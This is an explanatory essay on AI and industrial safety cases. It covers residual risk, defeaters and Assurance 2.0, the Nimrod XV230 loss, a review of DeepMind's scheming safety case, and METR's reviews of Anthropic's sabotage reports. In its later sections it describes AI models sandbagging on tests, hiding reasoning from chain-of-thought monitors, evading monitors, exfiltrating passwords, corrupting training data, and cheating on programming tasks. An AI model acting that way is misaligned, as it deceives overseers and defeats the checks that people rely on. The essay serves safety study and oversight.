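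An AI developer can test fewer parts. In the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, four of the eight inputs, including the number of people who would attempt large-scale harm, rested on expert judgement alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration, and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Cohere, another developer in the 2025 study, excluded some risks because it considered research on their likelihood too immature. That is hard to defend as a way of setting limits, since a risk can be large even when the evidence about it is poor.

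A developer can use a numerical limit without knowing the risk exactly. In the earlier misuse example, the protected assistant led to 0.2 extra successes a year if 20 novices persisted for 90 days, and 0.4 if 40 did. If the limit were 0.3, the developer would meet it under the first assumption but exceed it under the second. If it could not rule out the second, it could not justify claiming to be within the limit. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has been similarly cautious about capability, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

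The number may still mislead people who don't see the assumptions behind it. A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust the count of persistent novices as easily as a depot could adjust a valve's failure rate. A range reported with its inputs is less prone to both problems than a single figure.

A more modest option is to set measurable targets for individual barriers. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass a safeguard succeed. Such a target can be tested, unlike a limit on catastrophes, but a target in hours or dollars of effort would be a better guide to how the safeguard holds up against persistent users. Someone would still have to judge how much effort is enough to keep the harm rare.

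### Absolute risk and added risk

Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm from all sources. Added risk, which AI developers usually call marginal risk, is how much one system adds to the risk that would exist without it. In the misuse example with the protected assistant, the absolute risk is 0.4 successes a year, and the added risk is the uplift of 0.2.

One good reason to judge a developer by added risk is that refusing to give a dangerous answer that is already freely available elsewhere inconveniences legitimate users and protects nobody. But added risk can be misleading when several developers can cause the same harm. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, and novices switch to it, raising expected successes to 3.6 a year. If the first developer then removes its own safeguards, the figure stays at about 3.6, so its added risk is close to zero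 when absolute risk is highest. Each company can truthfully say that protecting its assistant alone would change almost nothing, although protecting both would prevent 3.2 successes a year.

The argument from added risk is stronger for AI assistants than for two neighbouring fuel depots, because a novice needs help from only one assistant. Each depot can flood the town independently, so a leaky wall at one does not justify a leaky wall at the other. The argument is weaker for AI if the assistants know different things, or if the competitor later repairs its safeguards.

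OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the reduction publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In the example, the overall risk condition would be easy to meet, because the total is about 3.6 either way. The requirement to be more protective than the competitor restrains OpenAI more, but very limited safeguards would satisfy it if the competitor had none.

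OpenAI's advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions, when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework attaches no such conditions to that step. The company's test for dangerous biological capability is more stable because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that competitors' later releases cannot change.

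Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. They warn that such provisions tie safety to industry practice instead of an absolute level. They also criticise Google DeepMind for discretionary wording, such as provisions that "may be updated if deemed necessary". Such wording lets a company respond to competitors even without a special clause.

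A developer could publish both the absolute risk and the amount its own models add, so that readers could see when a small addition came on top of a large total. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says, roughly, that Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to be candid about absolute risk even where the company's models add little to it.

Developers would have much less reason for these clauses if they all shared the same limit. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for common capability thresholds, with each developer proving its safeguards adequate before passing one, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the first proposed test is whether developers can monitor a system's behaviour sufficiently well. The companies would still have to agree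 on a number for "sufficiently", such as the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor is allowed to miss.

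## How doubts about sufficiency are found and weighed

Suppose the depot's limit is one petrol escape in 5,000 years. Its engineers calculate one in 10,000 years and conclude that the barriers are sufficient. They may be right, but they designed the tank and need permission to use it, and people tend to notice evidence for a conclusion they want. Because of this tendency, called confirmation bias, safety engineers have developed methods for challenging a safety case and judging which doubts should change its conclusion.

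A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. For example, "the shut-off shares a sensor with the alarm" is a defeater that someone can check, while "something may be wrong with the shut-off" is only a vague worry.

### Contradicting a claim and undercutting its support

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) explains three kinds of defeater using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as Tweety being a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is true, such as Tweety being too young to fly, though its species can.

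At the depot, the claim might be that the shut-off closes the valve every time the level gets too high. The evidence is a log of 30 successful monthly tests.

| Kind of defeater | Example | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The valve stayed open during a real overfill last year | The claim is false, so the depot has to change the device or claim less for it |
| Undermining | The technician filled in the log without doing the tests | The depot has no test evidence |
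| Undercutting | Each test raised a lever and never moved the float | The evidence covers only part of the device |

In the last two cases, the shut-off may work perfectly, but the depot's operators have less reason to believe that it does and need better evidence. An engineer can't answer either defeater by pointing out that nobody has shown the valve to be faulty.

### Removing doubts one at a time

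In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues apply this idea to safety cases in a method called eliminative argumentation. In this method, confidence in a claim grows only as people remove reasons to doubt it, so a successful test adds confidence only if someone can say which doubt it removes.

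Their example is the keypad of a medical device, and the claim is that its markings are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six reasons why this evidence might be wrong or insufficient:

- The experts reviewed an old version of the design.
- The review process was deficient.
- The logs are inaccurate.
- There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
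- The people in the trials were not typical users.
- The conditions of use were not typical.

In the example, the first four doubts have been removed and the last two remain. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6, read as "four out of six". It isn't a fraction, and it doesn't mean the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true. An analyst who added four trivial doubts and then removed them would reach 8|10 without learning anything about the users. Goodenough and colleagues therefore pay more attention to the remaining doubts than to the total. Even a count of the remaining doubts can mislead, because it gives a rusting tank floor the same weight as a smudged label.

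*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) treats a hazard as a defeater that contradicts the claim that a system is safe. A hazard analysis therefore provides the first doubts to list. The software company BlackBerry QNX had satisfied auditors with more conventional safety arguments for its operating system since 2010, and switched to the eliminative method for its 2018 certification. The company reports that the method appears to make the argument "more honest", though it is judging its own work.

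### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) keeps the usual positive argument for safety and adds a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Someone who instead tries to prove that a tank is "not unsafe" has to refute every way it could be unsafe, and may lose sight of why the design should work.

In the positive argument, Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims, if true, to guarantee the larger one wherever possible. Suppose the depot shows that overfilling and floor leaks together let petrol escape less than once in 5,000 years. This guarantees that the tank meets its limit only if petrol can't escape in any other way. The depot has to state that as a separate claim and support it with a hazard analysis. A critic can then see where the argument depends on having identified every way petrol can escape.

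Evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

weight of evidence = (chance if true − chance if false) ÷ (chance if true + chance if false)

In an invented example, a working high-level switch passes its lever test 99 per cent of the time, and one with a broken circuit passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass then has a weight of (0.99 − 0.05) ÷ (0.99 + 0.05), or about 0.9, as evidence against a broken circuit. A switch with a stuck float also passes 99 per cent of the time, because the lever bypasses the float, so a pass has zero weight as evidence against a stuck float. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers, but the comparison is the same.

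Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens to each doubt. Anyone who has one attaches it to the part of the argument that it affects. Until someone resolves it, that part counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion. There are three ways to resolve it:

- An investigation refutes the defeater. The argument stands, and the defeater stays on record for later readers with the same worry.
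- An investigation confirms the defeater, and the developer changes the system or the argument.
- An investigation confirms the defeater, but the developer judges it insignificant and explicitly accepts it as a residual doubt.

People can challenge defeaters too. In one example, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are sound. A critic objects that any of the three could fail soon. The electrician replies that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the objection for the bulb but not for the switch or wiring. The claim that the light works therefore stays unsupported.

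*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to an argument about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. One claim in the argument is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. A defeater applies to the evidence for this claim, so the developer has to defeat it, reduce its effect or accept it openly before relying on the argument to deploy the system.

### When a doubt is small enough to accept

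Bloomfield and Rushby call their standard indefeasibility. It requires that the developer has dealt with every identified doubt and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. It allows residual doubts that people have examined and consciously accepted.

With the depot's limit of one escape in 5,000 years, the analyst can calculate what each doubt would do to the result:

| What the analyst assumes | Average time between escapes | Within the limit? |
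|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 10,000 years | Yes |
| The operator fails to respond 15% of the time, not 10% | About 6,700 years | Yes |
| The wall leaks 15% of the time, not 10% | About 6,700 years | Yes |
| Both of these | About 4,400 years | No |
| The alarm and the shut-off share a sensor | About 2,900 years | No |

The doubt about the shared sensor could change the conclusion by itself, so the depot can't accept it. The depot could accept either the doubt about the operator or the one about the wall, but not both. An analyst who dismissed those two one at a time would get the wrong answer, so Bloomfield and Rushby also have the analyst consider how much the open doubts matter together.

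Small doubts also accumulate in a long argument. If a conclusion requires ten independent claims to be true, and the analyst is 95 per cent confident of each, confidence in the conclusion is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). But it is easy to trust such figures too much. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, all of which could give implausible results.

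Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It leaves practitioners to set thresholds for their own systems, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out. Two analysts could therefore follow the method carefully and still disagree about whether a doubt is credible.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. Another team can write it, so that the doubts do not all come from the people who built the original argument. A counter-case is easier to make than the original argument, since a single strong defeater can be enough.

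### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument, which has these main premises:

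1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
2. It would need that much stealth because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the model would be under comparable oversight.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro performs worse than humans on a set of stealth tasks and fails a set of situational-awareness tasks.
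4. The tasks reflect the abilities that a model would need for real scheming.

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, lacking either one is enough to prevent it. The company's case can therefore survive if its argument about one ability fails, as long as its argument about the other holds. But both arguments depend on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If a model can cause such harm without one of them, showing that it lacks that ability is not enough to rule the harm out.

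### The external review

In a preprint dated April 2026, Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to review the safety case. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they started and had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. The review mentions no comments or reply from the company. The reviewers contrast this limited contact with the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

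The reviewers found the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and they praised Google DeepMind for releasing the tests for others to use. They also approved of arguing that the model was unable to do harm, which avoided the harder task of proving that it had the right aims. They considered the argument unusually open about its weaknesses compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. Of the 20 defeaters they list, they mark ten as ones that Google DeepMind had already noted.

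The company published defeaters to its own safety case and called them important, but it still expected the case to hold in the near future. According to Barrett and colleagues, it did not estimate the risks from those defeaters or explain why the risks were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the defeaters were therefore still open.

The reviewers also had trouble finding out what the safety case covered. It did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which would be unfair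 if the paper was only exploratory.

### Other routes to severe harm

The reviewers carried out their own analysis of routes to harm to see whether all of them required stealth and situational awareness. They describe four groups:

- A misaligned model helps to write the company's safety tools and leaves weaknesses that a later model exploits.
- Staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to control.
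- A misaligned model causes harm directly, through a series of actions that each look innocent.
- An employee mistakenly gives a model too much access.

In an example from the last group, a researcher tests an agent in a supposedly isolated environment but gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords and sends them outside the company. Stealth and situational awareness would help it, but the reviewers consider neither necessary.

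An accident caused by too much access would contradict the claim in Google DeepMind's diagram of its argument that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It would not necessarily contradict the text of the paper, which mostly discusses harm through scheming, because such an accident needs no scheming. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the main claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm.

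The third group casts doubt on even the narrower claim. A deployed model has instructions, a memory and tools, which can give it much of the information it would otherwise have to work out. The software around it can also link harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence, so the model itself needs less stealth. The reviewers' diagram of the deployed system has 11 components, including the people who approve its work, and partly resembles the control structure in STPA. They say that Google DeepMind tested only one of the 11, the language model. This seems slightly harsh, since the situational-awareness tests ran the model as an agent that could change files. But the tests did not include the monitors, the approvals or memory that lasts between sessions.

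### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

To challenge the second premise, Barrett and colleagues looked for cases where people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that affected 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth. In both, the faulty code had access to an important system and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

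The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital's trading loss is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because it was less than half their threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, and a company could reply that its oversight is better at catching deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an ordinary mistake, and the reviewers found no evidence in the safety case that oversight would catch it. Google DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing from the past success of oversight over human employees.

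### How much the tests prove

Barrett and colleagues also judged how well the test results supported each claim, using five grades from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth in Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | It did poorly at covering its tracks and evading a monitor |
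| It lacks that level of stealth in real use | Weak | The surrounding tools and software could add to its abilities |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate | It failed widely |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak | The tasks are narrow and mostly last one session |

There is less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tasks check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They consider only two of the five stealth tasks clearly informative. Poor results on a third might have come from bad planning, and the other two depend heavily on abilities such as persuasion.

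The grades are judgements, and the reviewers chose not to put numbers on them because the likelihoods were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two graders found that grading made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases to show that the published argument doesn't justify its conclusion. They were not trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

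The first part of the counter-case disputes the use of test results to show that a model lacks an ability. A model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, so it can fail even if it has the ability. A failed test is therefore no evidence against perfect sandbagging. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, confirming that from tests alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. No set of behavioural tests could meet that standard, so this objection is mainly a reason to require other kinds of evidence.

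In the second, the reviewers argue that the company has not justified its reliance on human oversight. The safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. An AI system may work faster than people can check, and many copies of it may share the same fault. Human reviewers also get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. Google DeepMind's own tests found that models could sway people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

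The third is that testing the product is not enough. Developers keep updating their models, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. The model might interfere with the software that tests it, and commercial pressure might lead the company to weaken its oversight. A safety case would need evidence about how the company controls changes, protects its tests and makes decisions. Barrett and colleagues say that providing such evidence is normal in aviation and nuclear power, and that the gaps they found reflect the state of the AI field rather than a failing specific to Google DeepMind.

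It is unclear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed to these findings. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, without a fixed procedure, and their combined notes already contained many of the later findings. The more experienced readers spotted more problems. A few early concerns were dropped during the structured work, including the point that the safety case treats scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks. The method helped the team develop and organise its doubts, but a good unstructured reading might have found most of them. Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the review, so the review's favourable view of the method isn't independent.

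### Whether looking for defeaters overcomes bias

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, discusses objections from Nancy Leveson and other critics. Leveson has suggested that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticisms because they start from false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. People who have to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't.

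Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to answer this worry. They value external reviewers but note that these usually take part only occasionally and towards the end, so developers should look for defeaters throughout. How much this helps depends on how hard developers look. The bias that leads an engineer to overlook a shared sensor can also lead them to fill the list of defeaters with doubts that are easy to remove.

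Outsiders are a better check. In *Safety Cases*, a mailing-list discussion from 2014, the safety researcher Andrew Rae suggests asking which tests would reveal a problem if the system lacked the properties it needs. In his experience of many risk analyses of nearly finished designs, people corrected an unsafe design only when someone reviewed the analysis, not during the analysis itself. Peter Bishop of the consultancy Adelard replied that Britain's nuclear regulators require checks that are independent of the supplier and could in principle disprove its safety claim. Rae's observation is one professional's recollection, but it fits the Google DeepMind review, where outsiders added ten defeaters to the company's own ten.

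Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Reviewers with that aim may develop the opposite bias, because they have a reason to present every gap as serious. The use of Knight Capital may be an example. A developer's reply would help readers judge how serious the gaps are, which is one reason Barrett and colleagues recommend several rounds of exchange instead of a single review.

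### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Even an unbiased safety case could be a poor use of money. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases have a net benefit for safety. The main study relied on published work and on interviews about people's own experience. Accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differed too much to compare. Some researchers argue that the same effort would be better spent on detailed, prescriptive standards.

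Few safety activities of any kind have good evidence behind them, because accidents are rare, companies seldom share data, and nobody will pay to develop the same system twice to compare methods. So Habli and colleagues don't conclude that safety cases fail. They argue that it is more useful to ask whether a safety case works better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. To find out, researchers would need to observe how engineers use safety cases in practice and test rival explanations of what the work achieves.

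One possible explanation is that writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that had software generate its safety case could get a tidier document but lose most of the benefit. Another possible explanation is that a published argument lets outsiders find mistakes. The Google DeepMind review gives some support to this second explanation, because the reviewers could identify the premise about human oversight only because the company had written it down. But the review doesn't show that anyone changed the model, the oversight or a deployment decision as a result. It provides evidence that safety cases help people find problems, but little evidence about whether they prevent harm.

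### Whether the doubts ever end

A critic can always raise another doubt. The logs may be wrong, the person who checked them may have made a mistake, and so on. If a safety case had to answer every possible objection, no developer could finish one.

Goodenough and colleagues accept that the list of doubts has no natural end. In practice, they say, people stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and mark that point in the diagram. A reviewer can then see where the questioning stopped and disagree. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a marker for a firmer stopping point, where the premise and conclusion are logically equivalent and the inference between them can't be doubted. Most steps in an argument about a real tank or AI model don't have this equivalence.

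Rushby argues in *Indefeasible Assurance* that only an omniscient person could be certain that no future information will overturn a conclusion. His realistic standard is that careful people cannot imagine any such information. Someone who meets this standard has good reason to believe the conclusion, though it may still be false.

This standard is weak in that it depends on the imagination and thoroughness of the people who apply it. The experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander considered the possibility of a false touchdown signal, but dropped the doubt after hearing the contractor's account. A record of why they dropped it would have pointed a later reviewer to the faulty system test, but someone would still have had to check the wiring.

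## How remaining weaknesses are reported

By the time engineers finish a safety case, they usually know of several weaknesses they have not fixed. At the depot, they may be waiting for sealant to repair a cracked joint in the tank's wall, and they may have judged a doubt about the operator too small to pursue. Whoever decides whether the tank can stay in use needs to hear about both, and to know that the joint still needs repair while the doubt may not need any action.

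### Four things that can remain

| What remains | What it is | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with all barriers in place | Petrol escapes about once in 10,000 years |
| Residual doubt | A defeater that nobody has removed but whose importance someone has assessed | The wall may leak 15% of the time instead of 10%, which would still keep the tank within its limit |
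| Residual vulnerability | A known weakness in a barrier, or a known gap between barriers, that nobody has closed | One joint in the wall has cracked |
| Open hazard | A hazard that someone has found but nobody has finished assessing | Vapour can drift over the wall, and nobody has worked out how often it would ignite |

Some residual risk remains even when everyone has done their work properly. One fault can produce both a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the tank itself, and a doubt, which is a gap in what the analysts know. For example, the cracked joint is a vulnerability, and uncertainty about how fast it would leak is a doubt.

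Open hazards are the easiest to misreport because the calculated risk does not include them. If the depot reports one escape in 10,000 years while the vapour hazard is still open, that figure covers only liquid petrol. Someone might then write "low" beside the vapour entry to complete the form, which would make the list look finished even though nobody had learned anything more about vapour.

### What an entry has to contain

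When an inspector records a cracked joint, someone unfamiliar with the depot should be able to understand the problem from the entry and check later whether anyone dealt with it.

| Part of the entry | What the depot writes |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The sealant in the north-east joint of the wall has cracked |
| Route it opens | A delivery runs too long, the alarm and the shut-off fail, and petrol runs out through the joint |
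| Evidence | A water test on 1 March, with the measured leak rate and photographs |
| Likely harm | Petrol reaches the stream; escapes become ten times as frequent, at one in 1,000 years |
| Interim measure | A second operator stands at the inlet valve during every delivery |
| Owner | The maintenance manager, by name |
| Deadline | 30 June, after which the tank goes out of use until the joint is sound |
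| Person who accepts the risk | The depot's director, by name, until 30 June only |

The size of the risk depends partly on the deadline. Leaving aside the second operator, the chance of an escape during the four months to 30 June is about one in 3,000. If repeated delays of a few months extend the wait for the repair to three years, the chance rises to about one in 330, without anyone having decided to accept the higher risk.

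The owner has to get the joint repaired, and the person who accepts the risk has to be able to refuse it. A maintenance manager who can't take the tank out of use has no real choice about accepting the risk, so a reader would learn very little from that manager's signature.

The evidence in an entry can be a reference to a test report kept elsewhere. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), a procedure from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD), allows evidence to be held in several places as long as people can trace it. Each weakness also needs an entry. The gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times, but nobody recorded any of these failures in the defect log, so no manager had to take responsibility for the problem.

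### Hazard H73 on RAF Nimrod XV230

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). A training company has republished the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

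Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a bay low in the fuselage. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling. No barrier remained once the fuel was alight, because the crew could not reach the bay and it had no automatic system for putting out a fire, as he explained in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

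Several organisations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases for the MoD. The MoD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hazard that matched the accident, H73, was in both groups. Because the groups overlap, the unfinished share was at least 40 per cent but less than 70 per cent.

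Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was complete and ready to sign off. He also found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Many carried only a vague recommendation for "further work". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its internal procedures.

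The customer's project team could have learned more from BAE Systems' reports but did not read them carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them, and Haddon-Cave recalled that it did so during a PowerPoint session. Listing weaknesses in the body of a long report is therefore not enough if the people who decide rely on a summary that leaves them out.

The project team first signed off unfinished work. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. The rating did more damage than the open entry, because an open entry gives the next reader a reason to look into the hazard.

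Measured against the depot's entry for the joint, H73 falls short in most respects:

- **Evidence.** Nobody had properly assessed the hazard. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call".
- **Interim measure.** One was available. The RAF stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air after the accident, according to the MoD's response to the review.
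- **Owner.** The project team gave the management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision.
- **Deadline.** A recommendation for "further work" does not include one.
- **Acceptance.** The people who signed had not understood what they were accepting.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. A better form would probably not have been enough. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and people who believe that can complete a form without looking hard for hazards. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. BAE Systems' predecessor did not fit the permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989, and the RAF had used the ageing fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came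 from aircraft that were younger, less heavily used and without the equipment that probably spilled the fuel.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also recommended that each type of aircraft have one concise case, supported by a single risk register, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help to write both. Very few people at the Nimrods' home base had known that the safety case existed.

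In his speech, Haddon-Cave endorsed the view of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where further action is needed. He also complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. If a register gives 400 entries equal prominence, readers can miss H73 almost as easily as if it had been left out.

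Kelly described a related trap, in which a diagram contains the claim that all the hazards have been acceptably dealt with and refers the reader to a hazard log. The log's contents are more complicated than the claim suggests. Someone who checks only the diagram will see the claim and a reference to its support, and may not think to look further.

The lessons have reached other British regulators. The nuclear regulator ONR's guide for inspectors has an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings, and the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on such pitfalls. Renaming a safety case a risk case doesn't stop its writers from being complacent, but having to list the remaining risks in the conclusion makes it harder for them to finish without looking for those risks.

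### Anthropic's claims and METR's verdicts

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) similarly chose the term "risk report" for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were describing the risk as they saw it. They avoided "safety case" because it might imply that the company had achieved a level of risk set in advance. This is candid, but it leaves out the claim of sufficiency, so readers still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

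The testing organisation METR reviewed this report and two later ones.

| METR's review | What Anthropic claimed | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agrees |
| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees, but would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks |
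| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agrees, but finds the evidence in the report inadequate |

"Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The 2025 report covered nine routes to this, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and escaping from the company's control. The 2026 report covered eight.

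METR separately graded how clearly Anthropic had presented its evidence, how well the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. In all three reviews, it agreed with a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. METR also sorted its objections by severity. A "critical" objection would probably change the main conclusion, while a "significant" one is less serious but still creates real uncertainty about a claim. METR's final reviews contain no critical objections.

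### What METR disputed about sabotage

Anthropic's 2025 argument depended partly on being able to read the model's reasoning. Models such as Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that a model might conceal a harmful aim without putting the aim into words. Training could make this concealment a habit, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss it.

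Hidden misaligned reasoning becomes more likely if training has penalised suspicious reasoning, because the model may learn to continue such reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic first told METR that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. METR still thought hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

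In 2026 METR's main concern was whether Anthropic's tests would have detected bad behaviour. A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic generated new test scenarios for each run to reduce this problem. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR replied that models can probably recognise such scenarios as artificial, so the results mean little until someone measures how often this happens and how it changes the models' behaviour.

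METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, though it rated these cases low in severity. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR warns that the comparison was not rigorous. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but each missed case makes it more likely that the assessment missed others.

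Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain". This is a residual doubt because METR identified it, judged it significant and explained why it did not overturn the conclusion.

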